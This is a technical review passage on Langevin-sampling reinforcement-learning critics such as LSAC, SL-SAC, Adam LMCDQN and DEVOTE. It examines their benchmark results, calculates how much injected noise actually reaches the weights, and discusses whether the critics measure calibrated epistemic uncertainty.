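Ishfaq and colleagues describe their 2025 algorithm, Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (LSAC), as the first successful use of Langevin Thompson sampling in tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's motors. LSAC runs ten parallel chains and uses one to guide each actor update.

Each critic is distributional. It outputs a mean $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the return as Gaussian. The gradient that trains the mean is

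$$-\,\omega\,\frac{y - Q(s,a)}{\sigma(s,a)^2}\,\nabla Q(s,a),$$

where $y$ is the Bellman target and $\omega$ is the average of $\sigma^2$ over the data. Errors therefore count for less where returns are noisy. If half of the transitions have $\sigma = 1$ and the other half have $\sigma = 3$, then $\omega$ is 5, and the critic multiplies errors by 5 in the first half and by 0.56 in the second. A second gradient raises $\sigma$ when a randomly drawn target lies more than $\sigma$ from $Q$, and lowers it otherwise. Ishfaq and colleagues clip the drawn targets so that one extreme value cannot upset the fit.

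They also derive a posterior from this loss, but the derivation leaves out $\omega$ and assumes $\sigma$ is constant. With a constant $\sigma$, the weighting disappears and the loss is ordinary squared error. The derivation therefore does not cover the critic the agent uses. As in other distributional critics, $\sigma$ describes the spread of returns, not epistemic uncertainty.

Every 10,000 steps, LSAC retrains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, on the agent's experience and uses it to generate a million artificial transitions. Artificial transitions make up half of every training batch. Before a critic trains on them, the agent nudges each artificial action in the direction that raises the critic's Q-value.

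Training on generated transitions fits poorly with a posterior, because they contain no new evidence about the environment. The reward and next state also match the action before LSAC nudged it. Each nudge is small, about 0.0003 per motor on a scale from −1 to 1, but LSAC stores the altered actions and can nudge them again.

Ishfaq and colleagues tested LSAC on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs of a million steps. The table gives the highest average return with 90 percent confidence intervals. DSAC-T is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) with distributional critics, and REDQ trains an ensemble of critics.

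| Task | LSAC | DSAC-T | REDQ | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17,948 ± 1,724 | 12,703 ± 1,711 | 10,022 ± 1,298 | 10,543 ± 1,422 |
| Ant | 7,411 ± 155 | 6,153 ± 211 | 6,091 ± 129 | 5,297 ± 289 |
| Swimmer | 151 ± 11 | 129 ± 9 | 134 ± 22 | 76 ± 5 |
| Walker2d | 6,143 ± 394 | 5,880 ± 411 | 4,598 ± 318 | 4,535 ± 402 |
| Hopper | 3,839 ± 537 | 3,327 ± 588 | 3,002 ± 512 | 2,919 ± 165 |
| Humanoid | 8,545 ± 740 | 9,028 ± 792 | 7,213 ± 621 | 6,807 ± 734 |

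LSAC had the highest score in five of the six tasks, in a comparison that also included four older or diffusion-based methods. Its lead is clear in Ant and in HalfCheetah, where it scored 41 percent higher than DSAC-T. In the other four tasks, its interval overlaps with at least one competitor's.

Ishfaq and colleagues tested LSAC on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs of three million steps, and count it as the winner in nine. It led outright in eight and tied with four other methods at the maximum score in the ninth. Several of its leads were small, such as 941 to 938 in one task. It scored lower than DrQ-v2, a method designed to learn from images, on a sparse-reward task in which a cart swings up a pole (610 to 783). It also scored lower than Dreamer, which learns a model of the environment, on a four-legged running task (473 to 788).

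### Where LSAC's returns come from

Replacing LSAC's distributional critics with ordinary SAC critics reduced its returns significantly. To find out why, Ishfaq and colleagues compared the Q-values with the returns the agent collected over 1,000 episodes. The agent underestimated its returns by a small and often nearly constant amount with distributional critics, and by much more for most of training with ordinary ones. A constant error does little harm, because subtracting the same number from every action's value does not change which action is best.

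The synthetic data mattered in some tasks. Leaving out the nudged actions made a marginal difference in HalfCheetah but a larger one in Ant and Swimmer. How often the agent retrained the diffusion model made little difference.

In HalfCheetah, performance fell with too few or too many critics. Ishfaq and colleagues suggest that a few critics cannot cover the different regions of the posterior, and that with many, the actor trains on each one too rarely. The second explanation is plausible because extra critics add hypotheses that the agent has no time to act on.

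These results make it hard to attribute LSAC's lead over DSAC-T to Langevin sampling. Unlike LSAC, DSAC-T used no synthetic data, and in Ant it had 301,000 trainable parameters while LSAC had three million. Each training update in Ant took about 29 percent longer with LSAC than with DSAC-T, though LSAC was faster than REDQ.

Ishfaq and colleagues tested exploration more directly in two mazes with two goals each. In the first, a ball starts in the center. They trained each agent for 500,000 steps and mapped where it went in 200 evaluation episodes. LSAC found several routes to both goals. Of the other methods, only DIPO, which generates actions with a diffusion model, found more than one route. LSAC visited about as many cells as DIPO, or more.

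This is good evidence that LSAC learns varied behavior, but the ball maze is not a DeepSea-style test, because its reward depends on the distance to the goal and guides the agent at every step. The second maze, where a four-legged robot receives a reward only at a goal, is closer to one. The maps show what the trained agent does, and LSAC keeps SAC's bonus for variety, which can also spread out the agent's actions.

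### Rewards under a safety limit

Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), which Keswani and colleagues introduced in February 2026, has to collect reward while keeping its costs below a limit. The costs come from entering hazardous areas, hitting walls or exceeding a speed limit. Six reward critics, in three pairs, train with aSGLD. Their common target takes the lower estimate from each pair and averages the three results. A single quantile critic predicts the distribution of costs, and the actor maximizes

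$$\bar Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(s,a).$$

Here CVaR is the average cost of the worst half of outcomes. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when this average, computed over the agent's actual recent episodes, is above the limit, and falls when it is below. Suppose the limit is 25 and the last four episodes cost 10, 10, 30 and 40. A rule based on the mean, 22.5, would lower the penalty, but SL-SAC raises it because the worst two episodes average 35. Keswani and colleagues use real episodes instead of the critic's estimates because a critic that underestimates the risk would keep the penalty too low.

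The SL-SAC experiments covered ten tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five runs each. The table compares SL-SAC with the highest-return baseline among those whose average cost stayed within the limit of 25. "Lag" and "PID" denote two ways of adjusting the penalty in SAC and TD3 (a related actor-critic method). WCSAC is an earlier agent with a quantile cost critic.

| Task | SL-SAC return | SL-SAC cost | Best baseline within limit | Its return | Its cost |
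|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,104 | 3.6 | WCSAC | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,828 | 0.0 | WCSAC | 2,814 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d | 3,004 | 5.1 | TD3-Lag | 2,873 | 23.6 |
| Hopper | 1,293 | 12.5 | WCSAC | 1,040 | 15.4 |
| Humanoid | 5,184 | 0.0 | SAC-PID | 5,428 | 0.2 |
| Swimmer | 13.1 | 2.4 | TD3-Lag | 21.2 | 15.4 |
| CarCircle | 17.7 | 8.9 | SAC-PID | 28.4 | 11.3 |
| CarGoal | 22.2 | 10.1 | SAC-PID | 23.9 | 21.5 |
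| PointCircle | 46.7 | 19.2 | TD3-Lag | 69.6 | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | 11.0 | 16.9 | TD3-PID | 16.4 | 17.4 |

SL-SAC had the lowest cost in seven of the ten tasks, counting a tie with WCSAC in HalfCheetah. Its returns were lower than those of the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit in six tasks: Humanoid, Swimmer and all four navigation tasks. In PointCircle, its return was a third lower than TD3-Lag's and its cost was almost five times as high.

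Its average cost stayed within the limit in every task, but the runs varied widely, with reported margins of ±23 in Hopper and ±20 in PointCircle. Because costs cannot be negative, margins this wide around these averages mean that at least one of the five runs in each of these two tasks exceeded the limit.

Keswani and colleagues also tested agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, under a strict cost limit of 0.1. No agent met the limit, but SL-SAC settled at a lower cost than the baselines while keeping its returns high.

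In Walker2d, going from one pair of reward critics to three helped, but using five or ten pairs added little further benefit. SL-SAC with one pair still did about as well as the baselines or better, so the extra critics do not fully explain its results. How it combines the critics' estimates mattered much more. The agent failed to learn when the target and the actor used the lowest of all six estimates. If the estimates were independent Gaussian draws, the lowest of six would average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.56 for the average of three pairwise minimums. As with the rank-one ensemble of Nguyen and colleagues, a moderate increase in pessimism was enough to ruin the critic.

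Keswani and colleagues train the cost critic with AdamW, an ordinary optimizer without Langevin noise. They also tried aSGLD for it on three speed-limited tasks. In Walker2d, returns became more volatile and the agent did not stay consistently safe late in training. In HalfCheetah, costs oscillated more and took longer to settle. They argue that noise helps the reward critics because it drives exploration, while the cost critic needs precise updates to estimate the tail of the distribution.

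This is a sensible engineering choice, but it leaves SL-SAC without a measure of epistemic uncertainty for hazards it has rarely encountered, which is where a cautious agent would need one most.

### Other Langevin agents from 2026

Lin and colleagues extended their optimistic actor-critic to Atari games, where it performed about as well as DQN and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The result is modest for an agent designed to explore, but it shows that an algorithm similar to one with a theoretical guarantee can run with game screens as input.

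Some new agents described as "Langevin" use the dynamics in the actor to choose actions, and do not sample critic weights. Examples are the Langevin Q-Learning of Ki and colleagues and the agent in *Neural Actor–Critic Learning with Minimax Critics and Reflected Langevin Sampling* (2026). In a simulated 50-dimensional environment, the latter had an average return of 1.95 over 100 runs with a neural critic. Its average return was 1.60 with a linear critic and 1.58 with a quadratic one, slightly below the 1.62 of an agent that acted uniformly at random. Sampling actions well helps little if the critic's values are wrong, and it does not show whether they are wrong.

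### Good returns with the wrong uncertainty

High returns do not show that an agent's uncertainty estimates are right. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3, and two agents draw Q-values around these numbers, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with 0.5. Both agents choose the better action more than 99 percent of the time, so they collect nearly the same reward even though their standard deviations differ by a factor of five. Scores on DeepSea and the long chains are more informative, because an agent with far too little spread in its Q-values would never reach the reward. But an agent with too much spread scores almost as well, as long as it eventually settles on a good policy.

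Testing the uncertainty estimates directly would mean checking how often the true Q-value lies within the sampled range, as Shih and Liang did on their small grid. The papers on Langevin DQN, Adam LMCDQN, LSAC and SL-SAC did not report such a test. The closest are the bias measurements for LSAC, which cover the average error of the Q-values but not their spread.

Dwaracherla and Van Roy plotted the spread for Langevin DQN on a 10-row DeepSea grid. For each state, they added the standard deviations of the two actions' Q-values over the last ten episodes. After 10 episodes, the Q-values were uncertain in almost every state. After 40, the spread had shrunk in the bottom left corner, where the agent had been, but stayed large at the top left. The agent had visited those states many times too, but they lead to the unexplored right-hand side. A posterior should show this pattern, but the spread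 seems too large. Dwaracherla and Van Roy capped the plotted values at 50, on a grid where no return can exceed 0.99.

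## Do the samplers, as run, measure epistemic uncertainty?

Later Langevin agents may have the opposite problem from Langevin DQN, because they add so little noise that it may not affect the spread of their Q-values. Their papers do not report how far the noise moves the weights, but we can calculate it from the published settings.

### How much noise reaches the weights

A Langevin step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$ to every weight. In the Atari experiments with Adam LMCDQN, Ishfaq and colleagues used a step size of $10^{-4}$ and tried inverse temperatures of $10^{12}$, $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$. At the hottest setting, the noise per step has a standard deviation of

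$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times10^{-4}}{10^{12}}} = 1.4\times10^{-8},$$

and at the coldest, $1.4\times10^{-10}$.

With a bias factor of 0.1, which worked well across the games, the Adam-style term in the same update moves a weight by about $10^{-5}$ per step if the gradient keeps its sign. That is 700 times the noise at the highest temperature and 70,000 times the noise at the lowest.

Accumulated noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Even if the agent updated its weights at every one of the 12.5 million environment steps in an Atari run, and no gradient counteracted the noise, noise at the highest temperature would move a weight by only about 0.00005. If the last hidden layer had 512 units, as in DQN, and they all output 1, noise of this size in their outgoing weights would change a Q-value by about 0.001, while the rewards in training are −1, 0 or 1.

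At the coldest setting, the noise is so small that rounding matters. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighboring 32-bit numbers are $1.9\times10^{-9}$ apart, or 13 times the standard deviation of the noise. Noise added to the weight in a separate operation is therefore rounded away practically every time, although if the program adds it to the gradient step first, it occasionally changes how the updated weight rounds.

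For $n$ = 1 million transitions and target errors with a standard deviation of $s = 1$, the Bayesian inverse temperature for an averaged squared error, $n/(2s^2)$, is 500,000, and the noise per step would be 0.00002. The Atari settings use inverse temperatures 2 million to 20 billion times higher, so their target distribution is 1,400 to 140,000 times too narrow.

This calculation assumes that the program averages the loss over each minibatch, as deep-learning code usually does. Ishfaq and colleagues write the loss as a sum, which would lower the Bayesian value to 0.5 and widen the gap. A smaller $s$ could close the gap, but at $\beta = 10^{12}$, $s$ would have to be 0.0007. In the simplified Breakout experiments by van der Vaart and colleagues, the agent performed best with a width of 1.6.

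The table extends the calculation to two other experiments. The ranges cover every setting the researchers tried, and the Bayesian values assume a full buffer and target errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Experiment | Inverse temperatures tried | Bayesian value | Noise per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam LMCDQN, chains | $10^8$ to $10^{16}$ | 5,000 | $1.4\times10^{-10}$ to $4.5\times10^{-5}$ |
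| Adam LMCDQN, Atari | $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ | 500,000 | $1.4\times10^{-10}$ to $1.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| LSAC, HalfCheetah | $10^5$ to $10^9$ | 1,000,000 | $4.5\times10^{-7}$ to $1.4\times10^{-4}$ |

On the chains, every temperature was at least 20,000 times lower than the Bayesian temperature, but some step sizes were as large as 0.1, so the noise may have had some effect there.

For Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (LSAC), the Bayesian inverse temperature lies within the range of settings if target errors have a standard deviation of 1. Errors in HalfCheetah are probably much larger, because the agent collects a return of about 18,000 per episode. With a standard deviation of 10, the Bayesian value falls to 10,000, and all the settings are too cold. Ishfaq and colleagues list the inverse temperature as $10^{-8}$, which is almost certainly a misprint for $10^8$, since $10^{-8}$ would add noise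 with a standard deviation of more than 100 to every weight at every step.

LSAC also caps the size of the gradient plus the push at 0.7 but does not cap the noise. When the cap takes effect, it shrinks that sum relative to the noise, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. The effective temperature therefore changes during training in ways that are hard to reconstruct.

In Langevin DQN, Dwaracherla and Van Roy instead set the noise to $\sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise variance and $n$ is the number of transitions currently in the buffer. With Adam LMCDQN's Atari step size, a million transitions and $\sigma = 1$, the noise is 0.000014, which is a thousand times the largest noise in the Atari experiments and close to the Bayesian amount. It also shrinks as data arrives. The noise still requires some tuning, since Dwaracherla and Van Roy scaled $\sigma^2$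 with the depth of the DeepSea grid.

### What minibatch noise measures

A critic's weights fluctuate even without injected noise, because each minibatch gives a slightly different gradient. If these fluctuations were larger for unfamiliar actions, they could still measure epistemic uncertainty. We can check this for a critic that stores its Q-values in a table.

Suppose that an action accounts for a fraction $f$ of the transitions in the buffer, that its target errors have variance $s^2$, and that each minibatch contains $m$ transitions. Near the best fit, the curvature of the averaged loss for this entry is $2f$, and its minibatch gradient has variance $4fs^2/m$. By the one-weight formula derived earlier, the long-run variance for small steps is

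$$V = \frac{1}{2\beta f} + \frac{\eta\, s^2}{m}.$$

The first term comes from the injected noise. At the Bayesian temperature it equals $s^2/(fn)$, which is the posterior variance after $fn$ tries. The second term comes from the minibatches and does not contain $f$, because a rarely tried action has less gradient noise but also a proportionally weaker pull towards the best fit. The minibatch spread therefore reflects aleatoric uncertainty, since it depends on how random the targets are, not on how often the agent has tried the action.

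The Adam-style push changes this somewhat because it amplifies small gradients more than large ones, and rarely tried actions have small gradients. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for a buffer of a million transitions with Adam LMCDQN's Atari settings ($\eta = 10^{-4}$, $m = 32$, $\beta = 10^{12}$ and a bias factor of 0.1). The target errors again have a standard deviation of 1, and the last column is approximate.

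| Times tried | Posterior | Injected noise alone | Minibatch noise alone | Minibatch noise with the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.0018 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000007 | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0000007 | 0.0018 | 0.002 |

With the push, the spread is larger for less familiar actions, as it should be, but it varies only by a factor of four, while the posterior's width varies by a factor of 100. The agent is therefore too confident about actions it has rarely tried. This could also explain why the bias factor matters much more than the temperature in experiments.

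Raising the temperature to the Bayesian value would not be enough. Without the push, the entry for an action that makes up one in a million transitions takes about 5 billion updates to become nearly independent of its starting value. Preconditioning matters because the noise would otherwise act too slowly to produce the right spread.

Unlike updating a table, training a neural network on one state changes its values for other states. Small random changes can also grow during training, so even tiny noise may eventually lead to a different network. But the random choice of minibatches has the same effect and is a much larger disturbance.

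These changes can produce exploration without deliberate sampling. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul and colleagues found that a few updates to a DQN-style agent can change the highest-valued action in a large fraction of states, and suggested that this acts as a hidden form of exploration. An agent like Adam LMCDQN, which always takes the action with the highest current Q-value, would benefit from this exploration whether or not its weights approximate posterior samples.

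### Changing the temperature and the sampler

Ishfaq and colleagues found that Adam LMCDQN was very sensitive to the bias factor in Qbert, but that varying the temperature from $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ made little difference, even though this changes the size of the injected noise a hundredfold. The result fits the calculation above, because if the noise were driving exploration, its temperature should matter. But Qbert gives frequent rewards, so a better test would use Gravitar or Venture, the sparse-reward games where the agent had its clearest advantage.

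LSAC showed the same pattern in HalfCheetah. It was most sensitive to the step size and the bias factor, which also control the fluctuations that minibatches cause, and less sensitive to the temperature over a 10,000-fold range.

LSAC's critics would differ even without noise, because each chain has its own starting weights, minibatches and target network, and uses its own gradient to adjust the synthetic actions. Ishfaq and colleagues liken LSAC with Adam-trained critics to Bootstrapped DQN.

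In HalfCheetah, however, the agent performed better with aSGLD than with Adam. This is evidence in favor of the sampler as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the two methods also use gradients differently. Adam moves each weight along its rescaled average gradient, while aSGLD combines the raw gradient with a weaker version of that rescaled average. Comparing aSGLD with and without its noise term would be the cleanest test.

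The results for Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC) also leave open whether the sampler measures epistemic uncertainty. Keswani and colleagues found that training the reward critics with aSGLD instead of AdamW gave higher final returns and less variable costs. They attribute this to more diverse critics and to noise that helps the weights escape sharp minima, where small changes in the weights greatly increase the loss. Both effects could improve an agent without making its uncertainty estimates accurate.

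They also tried a more faithful sampler, which rescales the noise to match the gradient, but final returns were lower and the agent temporarily violated its safety limit early in training. They therefore kept the simpler noise and describe its long-run distribution as an approximation to the posterior.

This suggests that SL-SAC's performance does not come from accurate posterior sampling. But rescaling also changes the amount of noise. If a weight's gradient is typically about 0.0001, an RMSprop-style preconditioner multiplies the noise by 100. The faithful sampler may therefore have done worse because it had too much noise at that temperature. A fair comparison would tune the temperature separately for each sampler.

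The best evidence that injected noise helps is still that Ensemble Langevin DQN outperformed Bootstrapped DQN on DeepSea, where the noise was close to the Bayesian amount.

### Cold posteriors in supervised learning

Researchers had already found in supervised learning that Bayesian neural networks can predict better when sampled at a temperature below the Bayesian one. In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues sampled image and text classifiers from $\exp(-U/T)$, where $U$ is the negative log-posterior. At $T = 1$, which gives the exact Bayesian posterior, the averaged predictions were worse than a single network's after ordinary gradient descent training. Lowering the temperature improved them considerably. A cold posterior, with $T < 1$, treats each data point as if it were several, so it is narrower than the assumed model and prior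 justify.

On this scale, the Atari runs of Adam LMCDQN had temperatures between $5\times10^{-11}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$. Such a sampler is close to an ordinary optimizer.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues questioned how general the effect was. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler with momentum, and computed every gradient on the full dataset, which removes minibatch noise but requires enormous computation. Their networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and ensembles, and they found little need for a cold temperature. They attributed the earlier effect largely to data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of the same images. These copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood does not describe them correctly.

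A critic's Bellman targets are not independent observations either, so the Bayesian temperature may be wrong for them too. But if the targets repeat the same information, the correct posterior is *wider* than the formula implies, which favors more noise. An agent might still perform better with less, because too much noise makes learning unstable. The best temperature for collecting reward would then differ from the best one for measuring uncertainty.

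Izmailov and colleagues also found that the predictions of ordinary ensembles were about as close to the full-batch results as those of SGLD. An LSAC critic that behaves like a member of an ensemble may therefore not be much worse than one that runs standard SGLD. They found that even their accurately sampled networks generalized poorly when the test data differed from the training data. This is a concern for critics because exploration constantly takes an agent to states unlike those in its buffer.

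Newer work aims only to sample well near a solution that ordinary training has already found. In *From Global to Local* (2025), Hitchcock and Hoogland compared how faithfully several stochastic-gradient samplers represent the shape of the posterior around a trained network. SGLD with an RMSprop preconditioner did best. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combines ordinary optimization, several starting points and a newer type of Langevin sampler. This combination was up to ten times as fast as methods based on an established full-batch sampler, and its predictions and uncertainty estimates were at least as good. Both papers consider a fixed posterior, so neither tests samplers on moving Bellman targets.

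### Testing what a critic knows

We can test value uncertainty directly by fixing a policy, measuring its true Q-values by simulation, and comparing them with the critic's estimates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did this while developing an exploration algorithm called DEVOTE. They identified three problems in deep critics meant to represent epistemic uncertainty and tested a remedy for each.

One problem is that estimated uncertainty can vanish where there is no data. In one experiment, networks were trained on three tight clusters of 50 points along a line. A bootstrapped ensemble gave low uncertainty estimates in the gaps between the clusters, although its predictions there were wrong. Randomized prior functions didn't help, because a random ReLU network was almost a straight line over this range. When the trainable part cancelled that line at the clusters, it also nearly cancelled it in the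 gaps.

Their remedy is a random prior function made of waves,

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i),$$

with $M$ random frequencies $\omega_i$ and offsets $b_i$. The spread of the frequencies sets a length scale $\ell$. The prior's values at two points a distance $\ell$ apart have a correlation of about 0.61, and at a distance of $3\ell$ only 0.01. Cancelling the prior at the data therefore says little about its value far away.

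Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this on eight standard regression datasets. In each, they sorted the points by one input and held out the middle third as unfamiliar data. The detection score in the table is the probability that a badly predicted unfamiliar point has higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the prediction error.

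| Method | Detection score | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| ReLU priors | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Wave priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Wave priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The wave priors were better at detecting unfamiliar data, but the plain ensemble's uncertainty matched the actual errors more closely. An exploring agent mainly needs to detect unfamiliar states, while a cautious agent also needs to know how wrong its estimates might be.

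Langevin critics usually have a Gaussian prior over their weights. If such a prior mostly produces nearly straight functions, even a perfect sampler could underestimate the uncertainty between clusters of data.

### Random priors in Bellman targets

The second problem appears when a network with a random prior learns from Bellman targets. If $g$ is the prior and $f$ the trainable network, then $f$ learns as though the reward were

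$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

Suppose the real reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the prior is 3 at the current state and −2 at the next. The trainable network then learns from an apparent reward of −4.8. An exact fit would remove these artificial rewards, but a real network makes errors and passes them on through its targets.

DEVOTE therefore trains three networks. A base network learns the mean Q-value from the real rewards. A corrector, with output $c$, learns to output $-g$, so its sum with the prior $g$ is close to zero wherever there is data. The third network learns the discounted sum of the values of $g + c$ that the agent will encounter later. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that training the networks separately minimizes an upper bound on the usual loss, up to a constant factor.

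The test froze a partly trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and trained only the critics for two million steps. It then used six configurations of the cart and pole, with 20 pole speeds for each, and estimated the true Q-value at each point from 16 simulated runs. States the policy often visited counted as familiar, and those it rarely visited as unfamiliar.

Over three runs, separate training improved both the detection of unfamiliar states and the correlation with value errors at every length scale Diaz-Bone and colleagues tried. With the standard loss, uncertainty was almost the same everywhere. On a simulated running robot, separate training improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Neither method predicted values well in all the rarely visited regions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also caution that their one-standard-deviation bands are not calibrated confidence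 intervals.

### Networks that stop adapting

The third problem is that an exploration signal keeps changing. As the agent learns about one corridor, the uncertainty there falls, and the policy has to switch to another. Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to adapt to such changes. Diaz-Bone and colleagues observed this in a U-shaped maze without rewards, where more and more of the policy network's units became almost inactive and the agent stopped reaching new areas.

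Their remedy is to pull the weights part of the way towards fresh random values at regular intervals:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0.$$

Stronger resets led to better coverage of the maze. A moderate reset could remove nearly all inactive units while the agent still explored too little, so inactive units do not fully explain the poor exploration. DEVOTE resets only the exploration policy and the network that predicts future remainders, so it keeps what the base critic has learned about rewards.

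Langevin noise could in principle also keep a network adaptable, but the noise in Adam LMCDQN's Atari runs was far too small for this. Even at the highest temperature, the noise moves a weight by about 0.00005 over an entire run, whereas a reset with $\lambda = 0.5$ replaces half of each weight at once.

### How DEVOTE explores, and what its uncertainty means

With all rewards removed, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and of a running robot's range of speeds than any other method tested, and it matched the best of them on a DeepSea grid of size 50. The other methods were soft actor-critic, Thompson sampling with an ensemble, random network distillation (a novelty bonus), and an agent that learns a model of the environment. DEVOTE also had the highest returns in two tasks that combine frequent small rewards with a distant goal. In one, a four-legged robot moves through a maze, and in the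 other, a robot arm moves a cube. All results are averages over five runs.

When individual components were removed, the effect depended on the task. The resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps shifting, while the wave prior and separate training mattered more for the running robot. The type of prior made little difference on DeepSea, because each cell has its own input and almost any random function gives different cells different values.

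Part of DEVOTE's advantage may come from tuning. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each environment from four values by how well the agent explored. The best value was 1 in the maze and 7.5 for the running robot, so a user would need to tune it for each new task. They tested only agents that observe the state directly, not through images, and did not prove that the agent explores efficiently or that its uncertainty is calibrated.

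DEVOTE's uncertainty is also not a posterior over Q-values. The corrector's target is a fixed number, so the corrector can learn it from very few visits. In the slot-machine example, four plays of a fair machine leave its average payout uncertain by 0.25, but the corrector may already have reduced the bonus to zero. The remaining bonus measures how unfamiliar an action is, regardless of how noisy its rewards are.

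The final algorithm also adds up the *absolute* remainders along a path, which overstates the uncertainty of a long path, as do the bonuses that add standard deviations instead of variances. Diaz-Bone and colleagues made this change because it produced a stronger exploration signal, and it improved coverage in the maze and for the running robot. As in the Langevin agents, the change that improved exploration also moved the algorithm away from a strict posterior.

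### Calibration and joint predictions

Neither the detection score nor the correlation with error changes if every standard deviation is ten times too small. A calibration test, such as Shih and Liang's check of their 95 percent intervals, can reveal such an error. A 95 percent interval from a Gaussian that is 1,400 times too narrow, as the hottest Atari setting implies for the injected noise alone, would contain the true value only about 0.1 percent of the time.

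Calibrating the uncertainty for each action separately is still not enough for Thompson sampling, because the choice also depends on how the errors in the actions' estimated values are correlated. Suppose the values of two actions have normal posteriors with means of 5.0 and 4.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Each action's interval is the same whatever the correlation, but the agent chooses the second action 36 percent of the time if the errors are independent and never if they are perfectly correlated.

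A joint-prediction test therefore scores the probability that a model assigns to several outcomes at once. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband et al., 2021) applied such tests to supervised learning. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single outcomes well but did poorly on joint predictions, and the quality of a method's joint predictions determined how well it performed in decision tasks.

The papers on Langevin DQN, Adam LMCDQN, LSAC and SL-SAC report neither kind of test, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not include a Langevin critic in their comparison. Shih and Liang tested an SGLD critic on a small grid. It had good coverage, but its intervals did not narrow as the assumed amount of data increased, as posterior intervals should.

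The frozen-policy experiment could be repeated with a Langevin critic at three noise levels: zero, the published amount and the Bayesian amount. If the published noise gave the same intervals as zero noise, the injected noise would not be the source of the critic's uncertainty.
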